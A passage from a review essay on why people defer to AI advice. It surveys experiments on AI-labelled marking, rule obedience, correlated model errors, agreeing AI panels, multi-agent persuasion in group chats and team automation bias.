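Results are more mixed for experts who have the right answer in front of them. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek schoolteachers to review a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the 5 too harsh (the fair mark was 8), while others saw only one, which made it too lenient (the fair mark was 2). About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the 5, and the rest read that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

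When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if they thought the harsh mark came from a colleague, and 1.59 points if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased the gap by 0.30 points, or 22% of the gap under the human label. When the mark was too lenient, the average gaps were 1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The lenient result is too imprecise to rule out a label effect of 0.30 points, but an analysis of both groups together found that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

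A teacher who left the harsh 5 unchanged would have missed the fair mark by 3 points. On average, teachers removed only about half of that error, whoever had supposedly made it. Most of the remaining error arose because it is hard to move away from a number already on the page, whether or not it comes from AI. The AI label made this a little harder.

The label effect appeared among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, those in the humanities and those most confident with technology, but not clearly among the others. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these comparisons because the groups' margins of error partly overlap. If the pattern holds, the staff most confident with technology may be the wrong people to check an AI's marks.

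Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, used a task with no right answer. Each of 977 Americans saw 20 coins on a screen, and one coin vanished every second. They could press a stop button at any time and keep 10 cents for each coin left. The rule was to wait until a minus sign turned into a plus, which happened after 12 seconds, so following it cost them $1.20. Breaking the rule carried no penalty and harmed nobody. Half of the participants read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and the other half read that another person on the same survey site had.

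The two groups obeyed at almost the same rate, 64.3% for ChatGPT and 63.9% for the person. A formal test ruled out a difference of more than 6.7 percentage points in either direction. Participants felt less close to ChatGPT than to the other person, but this did not clearly affect whether they obeyed. Neither their general attitude to AI nor their trust in the rule-setter explained whether they obeyed.

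Suri and colleagues had expected people to obey the human more. Their result shows that an AI's instruction can be as effective as a stranger's, but it doesn't show that the AI has much authority of its own. People obey arbitrary rules at similar rates when the experimenter sets them, so participants may have been doing what they thought the experiment required.

The AI label increased conformity in the image tasks and for harsh marks, where answers could be right or wrong, but it made no difference to whether people followed an arbitrary rule. This would make sense if people follow an AI mainly because they think it is accurate. But the tasks differ in so many other ways that the comparison is only suggestive.

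### Three explanations

The simplest explanation is that people believe the AI knows better, and this fits the harder tasks well. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who trusted AI more were considerably more likely to follow its wrong answers. People were also more confident with AI in both sets of experiments, as they would be if it had persuaded them. People can also notice some of the AI's mistakes and still think highly of it. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 81.6% of participants who had received no warning said afterwards that they had spotted errors in the AI's advice. Those who had spotted errors put its error rate at about a fifth on average, and many people would reasonably follow an adviser with that error rate on a hard case.

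Belief in the AI's greater ability explains less on easy tasks, because someone who can see what is in an image has little reason to think an AI can see it better. It also doesn't fit the results for teachers well. Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the label effect on harsh marks to the AI's perceived ability, and suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. But they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague, whether the marks were harsh or lenient. It is hard to see how teachers could defer to the AI for its greater ability while rating it as less able. The teachers also gave these ratings after choosing their mark, so some may have been justifying their choice.

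The second explanation is that people follow wrong advice to save effort. They follow it less when money is at stake or the task is important. Neither changes the quality of the AI's advice, so both presumably make people think harder or check more, as this explanation predicts. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking used the chatbot less, but once they had opened it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its wrong answers.

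Effort can't account for everything, though. With the film questions, the least effort of all was to leave the box blank, and people with AI almost stopped doing so. Thinking harder also doesn't help someone who has never seen the film. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle should have made the chatbot more attractive as a shortcut, but people used it on 49.9% of puzzles, compared with 53.9% when they had unlimited time. They followed its wrong answers about equally often. (Typing a question to a chatbot takes time as well, so this is weak evidence against the effort explanation.)

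Liel and Zalmanson propose a third explanation, that people feel uneasy about contradicting an AI. They argue that the legitimacy of algorithms at work and in society puts normative pressure on people, whereas Deutsch and Gerard thought that a measuring instrument could hardly exert any. In support, Liel and Zalmanson report that discomfort at disagreeing with the AI partially mediated conformity, meaning that it statistically accounted for some, but not all, of the tendency to follow wrong advice.

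This is the most direct evidence that a person can feel social pressure with no colleague present, but discomfort is an ambiguous measure of it. Someone who suspects she has misread an image will also feel uncomfortable contradicting the AI, because she doubts herself. The pressure may also come from people behind the AI, since a crowd-worker might reasonably suspect that a client who supplies an AI's answer wants that answer back.

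The coin experiment shows more clearly that people sometimes go along for reasons unrelated to accuracy or effort. The rule contained no information about a right answer, and obeying it saved no work. It saved no time either, because those who stopped early had to wait out the remaining seconds. However, the experiment tested whether people obey a rule, which is different from accepting a claim.

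Unease is a poor explanation for the results on the film questions and the puzzles. People who went along with the AI despite private doubts would likely report low confidence, but confidence went up. On hard questions, then, people probably follow wrong answers mainly because they believe them, and effort affects how often they test that belief. Unease is most plausible as an explanation where people can see for themselves that the AI is wrong.

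### A design that would separate them

An experimenter could separate the three by recording what people think before they see the AI's answer, and again in private after they respond to it. Suppose 100 people classify an image correctly and write down their answers. They then see a wrong AI answer, and 30 submit it as their own. These 30 were not saving effort, because they had already classified the image themselves.

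The experimenter then lets each person bet privately on one answer. They win money only if that answer is correct, and nobody can link the bet to what they submitted. If 10 of the 30 bet on the AI's answer and the other 20 bet on their own original answer, then the 10 have changed their minds and the 20 submitted an answer they did not believe.

A second group of 100 would see the AI's answer before doing any work. If 45 of them submit it, up to 15 of the 45 may have done so to avoid the work. Some of the difference between the groups could arise because people in the first group stuck to an answer they had written down, as Deutsch and Gerard's students did. To test this, a third group could work out an answer without writing it down. The experimenter could also tell some participants that the AI is right 95% of the time and others that it is right 60% of the time. If people follow the AI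 because they believe it is right, more of those told 95% should bet on it.

Marcoccia and colleagues, Shaw and Nave, and Goulas and colleagues recorded people's answers only after the advice was available, so they can compare groups but can't identify people who had the right answer and gave it up.

Even the improved design would not measure silence in a team, because nobody in it has a colleague to tell. Its 20 unconvinced people would come closer to that silence, since they would have hidden a doubt from the experimenter. Declining a film question is almost the opposite of silence, because it records a person's uncertainty. When people with AI stopped declining, they might have been hiding their uncertainty, but their confidence ratings suggest that most no longer felt much. A team of such people would be quiet because nobody had doubts, so encouraging them to speak up would achieve little.

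The coin experiment suggests that colleagues could make deference stronger or weaker. Suri and colleagues also asked participants whether they would obey if they knew what share of other people disapproved of breaking the rule. With ChatGPT as the rule-setter, 44% would obey if at most a fifth of others disapproved, and 74% if more than four-fifths did. Other people's opinions affected their answers far more than whether ChatGPT or a human had set the rule. The Greek teachers could correct a harsh mark by typing a different number, without explaining themselves to anyone. Some of those who did so might have let the 5 stand in a staff meeting where three colleagues had already agreed to it.

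## Experiments in which several AI systems agree against one person

Suppose the analyst, no longer sure of her memory, gives the company's report to two more chatbots, and both put the debt at $40 million. She now faces a unanimous majority, as Asch's students did. Whether she should give way depends on why the three agree. If each read the report correctly, she has misremembered. But if the scan they all received had dropped a zero, they all repeated the same error, and the second and third answers give her no more reason to doubt her memory than the first did.

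Researchers have tested how people respond when several AI advisers, chat agents, voting teammates or robots agree against them. In most of the experiments, the participant had no human colleagues. The researchers recorded whether people switched answers, changed their opinions or adopted a group's wording, but none of them measured whether people stayed silent.

### What agreement between AI systems is worth

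If three AI advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, they are right 92.7% of the time when they all agree. If they effectively give one shared answer on half of the questions, because they learned from the same material, and err independently on the other half, a unanimous panel is right only 76% of the time, even though each adviser is still right 70% of the time. A person who disagrees with the panel, and who is also right 70% of the time with errors independent of theirs, should give the panel an 84% chance of being right in the first case and 58% in the second.

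She can't tell which case she is in from a single set of answers, though a long run of them gives a hint. Three independent advisers of this quality would all agree on 37% of questions, while the partly shared panel would do so on more than two thirds. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* calls this shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit". Easy questions also produce agreement, so she has to allow for them before blaming shared errors.

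Language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. In a second collection, of 349 models, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Errors were more alike among models from the same company, and also among more accurate models, even from different companies. A team that consults the three best chatbots may therefore get the same wrong answer from all of them.

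Newer work supports this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, fewer than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Flawed questions may explain some of the overlap. In a small exploratory study, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models got the same 6 of 46 questions wrong. The paper lists flawed questions and shared training biases as possible causes.

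People may not allow for any of this. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models correlation neglect, the mistake of treating overlapping sources as independent and so counting the same evidence twice. In the example above, a doubter who made this mistake would be 84% confident that the panel was right, when only 58% confidence was justified.

### Unanimous and divided panels

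Tsuchiya and Baba ran the most detailed test of AI panels, with 348 people from a Japanese crowd-work site. Each person made 50 predictions in one of three tasks: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. In the first study, 260 participants answered before and after seeing advice from one, three or five AIs, each of which gave a short explanation. The AIs were simple statistical models built from the same 500 past cases, so they probably shared some errors.

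Before seeing any advice, people were right 64% of the time. Three AIs helped slightly more than one on the income and dating tasks. Final accuracy on the income task averaged 73.7% with three AIs and 70.6% with one, and the medians on the dating task were 68% and 64%. The number of AIs made no clear difference on the reoffending task. Panels of five were not reliably better than a single AI on any task.

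The level of agreement among the AIs mattered much more than the number of AIs. The table shows how often people switched to the answer given by the AI, or by the panel's majority, after disagreeing with it.

| Advice | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| One AI | 54% | 33% | 43% |
| Three AIs, unanimous | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, split 2–1 | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, unanimous | 88% | 67% | 65% |
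| Five AIs, split 4–1 | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, split 3–2 | 30% | 21% | 28% |

Compared with a single AI, a unanimous panel swayed people far more and a panel split 2–1 swayed them somewhat less. These effects partly cancel out, which helps explain why panel size made so little difference overall.

The same pattern held when the AIs were wrong. People who started with the right answer gave it up in 79% of cases on income, 58% on reoffending and 68% on dating when all three AIs gave the same wrong answer. When one of the three AIs agreed with them, they gave it up in 40%, 25% and 35% of cases. These figures are rough, since results varied widely between participants, probably because each saw only a handful of such cases.

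In panels of five, switching fell from 67% to 38% on reoffending and from 65% to 42% on dating when a single AI dissented. On income it fell from 88% to 74%, which could be due to chance. This resembles the effect of an ally in Asch's experiment, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, Asch decided when his dissenter would speak, whereas these AIs disagreed on their own. They were more accurate when they agreed, so people had good reason to follow unanimous panels more often. Second, there were only two possible answers, so an AI that disagreed with the majority always agreed with the person who doubted it. The experiment therefore can't show whether a dissenter who gave a third, equally wrong answer would also have helped people resist the majority, as one did in Asch's experiment.

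Disagreement among the AIs also had drawbacks. People became more confident after a unanimous answer and less confident after a 2–1 split. With five AIs, their accuracy improved after a 4–1 split but not after a 3–2 split, and some participants said that disagreement confused them.

In a second study, Tsuchiya and Baba gave three-AI panels human faces, names and a chatty tone, and tested them on 88 new participants. Neither accuracy nor switching changed reliably. On income, for example, people switched 63% of the time with the human-like panel and 64% with the plain one. Each group had about 30 people, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

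### Agents in a group chat

Agents that chat are more like colleagues than advisers that each give one answer and then stop. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) had more than 90 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents, which opposed the participant on one topic and agreed on the other. The arguments were the same in every condition. When there were several agents, they took turns presenting the arguments, so a larger group added voices without adding content.

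When the agents disagreed with the participant, people facing three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while people facing one moved 0.16 points away. This is a fairly large difference, about 0.7 standard deviations. People facing five agents did not differ reliably from those facing one. Song and colleagues suggest that participants felt five agents were trying to take away their freedom to decide, so some refused to change their minds. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result. However, *The More, The Stronger?* (2025), in which people discussed two paintings, found larger opinion shifts with five agents than with one.

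Participants also rated how obliged they had felt to agree. On the two topics, the ratings averaged 3.8 and 3.7 out of 7 with five agents, compared with 3.1 and 2.9 with one. Few people said they had felt pressure when asked directly: one (3%) with one agent, four (12%) with three and six (20%) with five. Some blamed the host, another agent that ran the discussion and pointed out that the others all agreed. One participant said this "made me feel like an outsider", though only for a split second.

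In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, Lee and Lee (2026) varied how many AI agents opposed a participant and when. Each of the 127 participants discussed one factual question and one question of values with three agents, in four rounds of group chat. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant throughout. In the minority condition, only one did. In the diffusion condition, one agent opposed the participant from the start, a second joined it in the third round, and the last joined in the fourth. Participants reported their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50, and their confidence from 0 to 100, at the start and after each round.

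A companion paper, *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (Lee and Lee, 2026), reports the effect sizes as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. On factual questions, opinions changed more in the majority condition than in the diffusion condition (g between 0.68 and 1.06, depending on the round). Midway through, confidence was higher in the majority condition than in the minority condition (0.67 to 0.80). By the end, confidence in the diffusion condition had also overtaken confidence in the minority condition (0.77), so watching agents come to agree one by one may feel like watching evidence build up. On questions of values, the differences were small and inconsistent.

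The large opinion effects measure change in either direction, so they include people who moved further from the agents. When Lee and Lee took direction into account, the overall difference between the majority and diffusion conditions narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants' comments suggest why. Some checked the agents' claims and became surer of their own view, and others thought the agents sounded scripted and concluded that they were working together. In the minority condition, some dismissed the agents on their own side as "yes-men" and took the lone opponent more seriously because it seemed independent.

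### Losing a vote and joining a consensus

*How Being Outvoted by AI Teammates Impacts Human-AI Collaboration* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants designed a bridge truss with two AI teammates. All three had equal votes, so the AIs could overrule the participant, whereas a person with AI advisers can still submit her own answer. The experiment varied how the AIs voted and how good they were. According to Psychology Today's *When AI Overrules You*, 175 engineering undergraduates each completed 30 trials. In every trial, all three teammates proposed a design move and then voted. Participants could not stay silent, so the experiment shows how people react to being outvoted after stating their view.

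Outvoted participants showed no strong negative emotions if the team's choice turned out well. But changes in their self-confidence did not correspond to whether the team's choice was better or worse than their own. Psychology Today reports that their self-confidence rose when poorly performing AIs outvoted them. This is reasonable if they could see that they had been right, but it may also make people overconfident.

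Hu and colleagues also found that one low-performing AI was enough to harm the team significantly. This can happen even if nobody defers to it. Suppose a person who is right 70% of the time and two AIs that are each right 80% of the time vote independently on yes-or-no questions. The majority is right 86% of the time. If one of the AIs is right only 40% of the time, that figure drops to 71%.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, studied how groups reach agreement without a vote. In groups of 24, random pairs described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. After each round, both partners saw the other's description and a score for how similar the two were. Language-model agents made up between none and three quarters of the group. With one agent for every seven people, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in all-human groups.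 They were 23% less alike when agents made up a third of the group, and 15% less alike when agents made up half. At three quarters, agreement recovered, but around the agents' way of describing the shape. These groups settled on words like "triangle" and "square", whereas people in mostly human groups had settled on words such as "rabbit" and "sit".

Afterwards, participants looked back at nine of their exchanges, guessed whether each partner had been a human or an AI, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to adopt the partner's wording. They were 0.46 points less willing when they thought the partner was an AI, but more willing when the wording was closer to the group's average description (a coefficient of 0.23). In groups that were three-quarters AI, the reluctance to adopt wording from supposed AI partners disappeared and even reversed, yet participants agreed less with the description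 their group ended up with.

That combination looks like normative conformity, but the aim of the game was to match one's partner, so adopting the common wording made sense even for someone who disliked it, as in Morris and Shin's model. People may also have guessed "AI" when they didn't like the wording, which would be another explanation for their reluctance. A group that was three-quarters AI contained only six people.

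### Is the pressure normative or informational?

Song and colleagues conclude that groups of agents exert normative but not informational pressure. Adding agents made people feel more obliged to agree, but people did not report being more influenced by the agents' opinions as evidence. Song and colleagues suggest that people see several agents as one system repeating itself. *Multi-Agent Systems Shape Social Norms for Prosocial Behavior Change* (2026) also points to social pressure. In its experiment, agents urged people to donate part of their payment to charity, and participants felt more peer pressure from agents that shared their group identity than from those that did not (4.75 against 3.11 on average).

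Tsuchiya and Baba present their results as a counterexample, arguing that people treated agreement between AIs as a sign that the answer was correct. One participant wrote that "the majority seemed more correct, so I followed it". Another wrote, "I felt I had to go along", so both motives were present. But normative pressure is unlikely to be the main cause, because average ratings of felt pressure never exceeded 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, even though unanimous panels changed most people's answers. Lee and Lee's results fit this view, since the agents' agreement mattered more on questions of fact.

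The choice of task probably explains much of the dispute. Song and colleagues used topics with no right answer and gave every group the same arguments, so extra agents could add little evidence. Tsuchiya and Baba used hard predictions with a right answer, where a second opinion is useful.

In Asch's line task, people can judge the answer with little need for a second opinion, and researchers have repeated it with robots. *Children conform, adults resist* (Vollmer, Read and colleagues, 2018) tested 60 adults, a third of them alone, a third with three coached people and a third with three small humanoid robots. Only the coached people lowered the adults' accuracy. But among 43 children aged seven to nine, those who sat with robots did worse than those who worked alone, and 74% of their errors on the rounds where the robots answered wrongly matched the robots' answer.

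The contrast between adults and children is less clear than the title suggests. With 20 adults per group, the margin of error rules out an effect of robots on adults as large as that of people, but not one as large as the robots' effect on children. Results from other robot studies also conflict. Vollmer and colleagues cite an experiment by Brandstetter and colleagues in which four robots failed to sway adults even when the lines were hard to judge. *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025) cites one by Salomons and colleagues in which people did conform. In Sasaki and Inaba's own experiment, 480 people discussed healthy eating with an AI that tried to persuade them, while a second AI took part as a fellow listener. People changed their attitudes more when the second AI was persuaded, and less when it resisted.

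Adults seem to resist machines that contradict what they can plainly see, and to follow them when the answer is uncertain. The analyst's case is in between, because she saw the right figure but now has only her memory of it. If the pressure on her is mainly informational, learning that all three chatbots read the same damaged file should restore her confidence. If the pressure is normative, she could know this and still feel like the odd one out, as a few of Song and colleagues' participants did among agents they knew were artificial.

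## Experiments on groups: do teams catch AI errors or adopt them?

Three chatbots that read the same damaged file can't correct one another, but a human colleague might. Four people should be more likely to spot the wrong debt figure than the analyst alone, but only if each of them checks it and anyone who doubts it tells the others.

The experiments in this section mostly measure whether a group's final decision agreed with the AI. One also recorded which facts people mentioned, but none counted the members who had doubts and kept them to themselves.

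### A second person in the cockpit

In the late 1990s, the psychologist Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier of NASA studied how people use automated aids in simulated flight. They distinguished omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the aid didn't alert them to it, from commission errors, in which people follow the aid without checking it or even though other instruments contradict it.

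Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. An aid announced most of these events, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

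A second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. On average, the students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. The published version, *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), concludes that teams and solo performers were equally likely to make both errors.

The unannounced events were not hard to see. In a companion experiment, students flying alone without the aid missed an average of 0.18 out of six events, while those with it missed 2.44. So a partner watching the gauges should have caught most of what the pilot missed. Even if each member of a pair independently missed 31% of the events (1.85 out of 6), both would miss the same event about 10% of the time. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment was large enough to detect a drop of that size.

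The set-up gave the second person reasons to watch less closely. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also had to work through 75 multiplication problems. Skitka cites earlier research on social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. In one experiment, people watching a screen for brief flashes made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone. Co-pilots who did spot an error still had to tell the pilot, and the error counts don't show whether a co-pilot missed an error or noticed it and kept quiet.

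In a parallel study at NASA, pilots in two-person crews also made these errors, but no pilots flew alone for comparison.

### Groups that agreed with a weak tool

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked online workers to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each case came with a short profile and a yes-or-no prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used. Participants first did practice cases and learned how often the tool had been wrong. They then judged six more cases, either alone or in a group that had to agree on an answer in a chat room. Each correct answer earned a 40-cent bonus.

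Ninety-three individuals and 92 groups took part. The tool was right on only 56.7% of the cases that the researchers drew from, so participants had good reason to doubt it.

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the tool | 60% | 73% |
| Accepted its wrong answers (overreliance) | 53% | 68% |
| Rejected its right answers (under-reliance) | 37% | 24% |
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |

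All of these differences except the last are statistically significant. Groups followed the tool more often whether it was right or wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

Assignment was not fully random, because anyone who waited more than five minutes for teammates was moved to the individual condition. This group made up 22 of the 93 individuals, but they are unlikely to explain the result. If the other 71 had agreed with the tool as often as groups did, the 22 would have had to agree with it only 18% of the time to bring the average down to 60%. In the practice cases, people in the two conditions had also been about equally accurate and had followed the tool about equally often.

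The tool's prediction was always the first message in the chat room, and the chat logs show that some groups started from there. One opened with "I agree with the machine prediction." Others used the tool to support a view they already held or to settle an argument, as in "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Some members challenged the tool, and one pointed out that it "was wrong on many cases in the learning part". Other groups never mentioned it.

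Using the tool as a tiebreaker could account for most of the groups' extra agreement with it. Suppose each group member independently agreed with the tool 60% of the time, as the individuals did. In a group of three, the majority would then agree with it 65% of the time. But dropouts had left 43 pairs and 49 groups of three, and a split pair has no majority. If split pairs always went with the tool, pairs overall would agree with it 84% of the time, and the average across all groups would be 74%, compared with the 73% that Chiang and colleagues found. The same calculation gives 65% for the tool's wrong answers (they found 68%) and 77% for its right ones (they found 76%).

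The match may be partly luck. Members of a group saw the same profile, so they probably split less often than independent judges would, and pairs surely didn't defer to the tool every time. Still, if groups habitually let an AI settle their disagreements, they can follow it more than individuals do without anyone changing their mind or feeling pressure to conform. Comparing the pairs with the groups of three would show whether this happened, since the calculation predicts a large gap between them.

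Working in a group did have benefits. Individuals were much less confident in decisions that went against the tool, but group members were not. Group members who correctly rejected a wrong prediction rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5, compared with 3.81 for individuals. Individuals were also 14 percentage points less accurate on Black defendants than on White ones, while the gap for groups was 1.8 points.

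We can't tell how many members disagreed with the tool and typed nothing, because the researchers didn't ask for anyone's own prediction before the discussion. The software also removed people who did nothing for more than two minutes, so some of the quietest participants are missing from the data.

### Talking before or after seeing the AI's answer

A much smaller experiment found the opposite. In *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*, Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave master's students 19 multiple-choice logic puzzles and a simulated chatbot's answers. The chatbot was right on 13 puzzles, including the first nine, and wrong on six. Students first answered each puzzle privately and rated their confidence. Then 22 of them saw the chatbot's answer and decided alone, while the rest worked in teams of four.

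Each team followed one of two orders. AI-first teams saw the chatbot's answer and then had two minutes to discuss it. Group-first teams discussed the puzzle for a minute and agreed on an answer, then saw the chatbot's and had another minute to decide.

Teams showed significantly less automation bias than individuals. Automation bias here meant switching from a right answer to a wrong one after the chatbot gave a wrong answer. AI-first teams finished with 79% of the puzzles right, group-first teams with 75% and individuals with 69%. The chatbot alone got 68% right, and neither kind of team did reliably better.

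These results rest on very few teams. Natali and colleagues report six, but their error counts are consistent only with seven, three AI-first and four group-first. Seven teams facing six wrong AI answers each would make at most 42 decisions, and only those where the team started out right could show automation bias. The gap between the two orders is less than one puzzle per team.

Group-first teams showed less automation bias than AI-first teams but more often stuck with a wrong answer when the chatbot was right. Natali and colleagues suspect that early discussion made the group-first teams attached to their answer. These teams also had half as long to consider the chatbot's answer, so the experiment can't separate the effects of order and time.

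The paper calls deliberation with peers "the most powerful booster of human performance", but its error counts suggest that the chatbot helped more. The four group-first teams answered 76 puzzles in total. A confidence-weighted vote of their private answers would have got 38 wrong. The teams got 32 wrong after a minute of discussion, and 19 wrong after seeing the chatbot's answer. That last step included another minute of discussion, which may explain some of the 13-error drop, but the first minute had removed only six errors.

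Teams may also resist a chatbot's wrong answer simply because several people would have to change their minds instead of one. When a team's starting answer is right, usually more than one member holds it. That protection disappears if only one member is right, as in the analyst's meeting.

### When the AI knows something nobody else does

In a hidden profile task, each team member holds facts that the others lack. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, gave 81 student teams such a task. Each team had to choose the best of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while the others each had four good and six bad. Everyone knew 16 of the 40 facts, but only one person knew each of the other 24. As a result, most people started out preferring a weaker candidate.

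Some teams included a chatbot called Alex that ran on GPT-3.5. In one condition, Alex had all the facts and recommended the best candidate. In another, it replaced one of the three people and had only that person's facts, so it recommended a weaker candidate. The teams did not know how many of the facts Alex had.

| Team | Chose the best candidate | Unshared facts mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 28% | 39% |
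| Three people and a fully informed chatbot | 68% | 79% |
| Two people and a partly informed chatbot | 29% | 58% |

Random guessing would pick the best candidate 25% of the time, so the teams of three people did hardly better than chance. About three-fifths of the facts that only one member knew never came up. As in Stasser and Titus's experiment, members who didn't mention a fact weren't necessarily keeping a doubt to themselves.

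The fully informed chatbot helped a great deal. It recommended the right candidate, so teams had no error to catch in its recommendation, and 19 of the 28 teams chose that candidate.

The partly informed chatbot is a better test. Of the 22 teams the researchers filmed, nine (41%) chose the weaker candidate Alex had recommended. The others went against its advice but seldom chose the best candidate. All eight teams in this condition that chose the best candidate had a member who already favoured that person before the discussion. No team seems to have found the best candidate by combining Alex's facts with its own.

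Zercher and colleagues describe three distortions in teams with the partly informed chatbot. These teams trusted it less than other teams trusted the fully informed version (3.21 against 3.47 out of 5). They also questioned its answers more and asked for its advice more often. Finally, they discussed the facts that only the chatbot had nearly twice as much as those that only one of the two people knew, and almost three times as much as those that only the other knew. This extra attention did not improve their decisions.

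Their explanation is that nobody else could confirm what Alex said. People readily accept a fact from a colleague when others know it too, but they may wonder whether a chatbot made up a fact that nobody on the team has seen. Alex's facts were all true, and its recommendation was wrong only because it lacked the other facts. The teams should have rejected the recommendation and kept the facts, but many seem to have become suspicious of both and gone back to the candidate they had first preferred.

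This situation is common at work, where a chatbot may have read one document but not the others. But the teams in this condition also had two people instead of three, which may have affected the discussion. GPT-3.5 was also much weaker than the models people use now.

An AI can also help groups share facts without recommending anything. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) compares groups of three that had no AI, an AI that assisted individual members, or an AI that facilitated the whole discussion. It reports that the facilitating AI was best at bringing out information about the right candidate. In half of the groups with this facilitator, at least two members ended up with access to information about all of that candidate's outstanding qualities.

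### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the researchers counted differently. Chiang and colleagues included wrong answers that group members would have given without the tool, while Natali and colleagues counted only cases where people gave up a right answer. The experiments also differ in almost every other way.

| Study | Could members check the answer? | Own answers recorded before the AI's? | Groups compared with individuals |
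|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | Yes, on the instruments | No | No difference |
| Chiang and colleagues | No | No | Accepted more wrong answers |
| Natali and colleagues | Often, by solving the puzzle | Yes | Gave up fewer right answers |
| Zercher and colleagues | Only by pooling everyone's facts | Yes | No individuals to compare |

The most important difference is probably whether members can check the answer. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the chatbot is wrong, but nobody can show that a particular defendant will reoffend. A group that disagrees about the defendant has little more than opinion to go on, and deferring to the tool is a convenient way to end the argument. The debt figure is more like the puzzle, as long as someone checks the annual report.

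The flight crews show why that condition matters. Pairs did no better than individuals, even though the gauges were always right and in plain view. Being able to check an answer helps a team only if someone checks it and the person at the controls finds out the result.

The AI's accuracy does not explain the conflict by itself. Natali and colleagues' chatbot was more accurate than the reoffending tool and started with nine right answers in a row, which should have made teams follow it more, not less. But accuracy determines whether following the AI more often helps. In Chiang and colleagues' experiment, working in a group raised acceptance of the reoffending tool's right answers by 13 percentage points and of its wrong ones by 15. At those rates, groups do better than individuals if the AI is right more than about 54% of the time. If people followed an AI that was right 80% of the time as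 often as they followed the reoffending tool, groups would be correct in 67% of cases and individuals in 60%.

When AI systems are good, a team can do well while rarely overruling them. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied quiz teams in which people could draw on answers from two AIs. The teams got 81.7% of the questions right, while the people alone got slightly more than a third. Only 7.7% of the final answers differed from both AIs' answers. Someone who always knew which AI to trust would have got only about three-quarters right, so most of the answers that differed from both were probably correct. Highly confident people departed from the AIs more often, but even they kept their original answer only 38.1% of the time.

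Recording private answers first could protect a team by showing when it is split and by preventing members from claiming afterwards, even to themselves, that they agreed with the AI all along. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that accuracy improves when people and an AI judge independently and someone then combines their answers, which supports keeping judgements separate at first. But in Natali and colleagues' study, people working alone also wrote down their answers first, so this step can't by itself explain why teams did better than individuals. It may have helped teams more, because they had four answers to compare.

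Asking people for private answers before a discussion can also preserve their mistakes. Zercher and colleagues first asked everyone for a preference, in a task designed to make most of those preferences wrong. The teams of three people mostly chose a candidate that at least one member had favoured from the start. They might have done so anyway, since the experiment had no condition in which people began the discussion without stating a preference.

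Chiang and colleagues measured diversity within groups by using an earlier set of cases to see how much each member's predictions depended on a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge. More diverse groups followed the tool less but were not more accurate. This would make sense if they split more often and had no good way to decide who was right. *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025) suggests that it is more useful for members to differ in what they know and how sure they are of it. The others have a reason to listen if the person who knows the answer is also the most certain.

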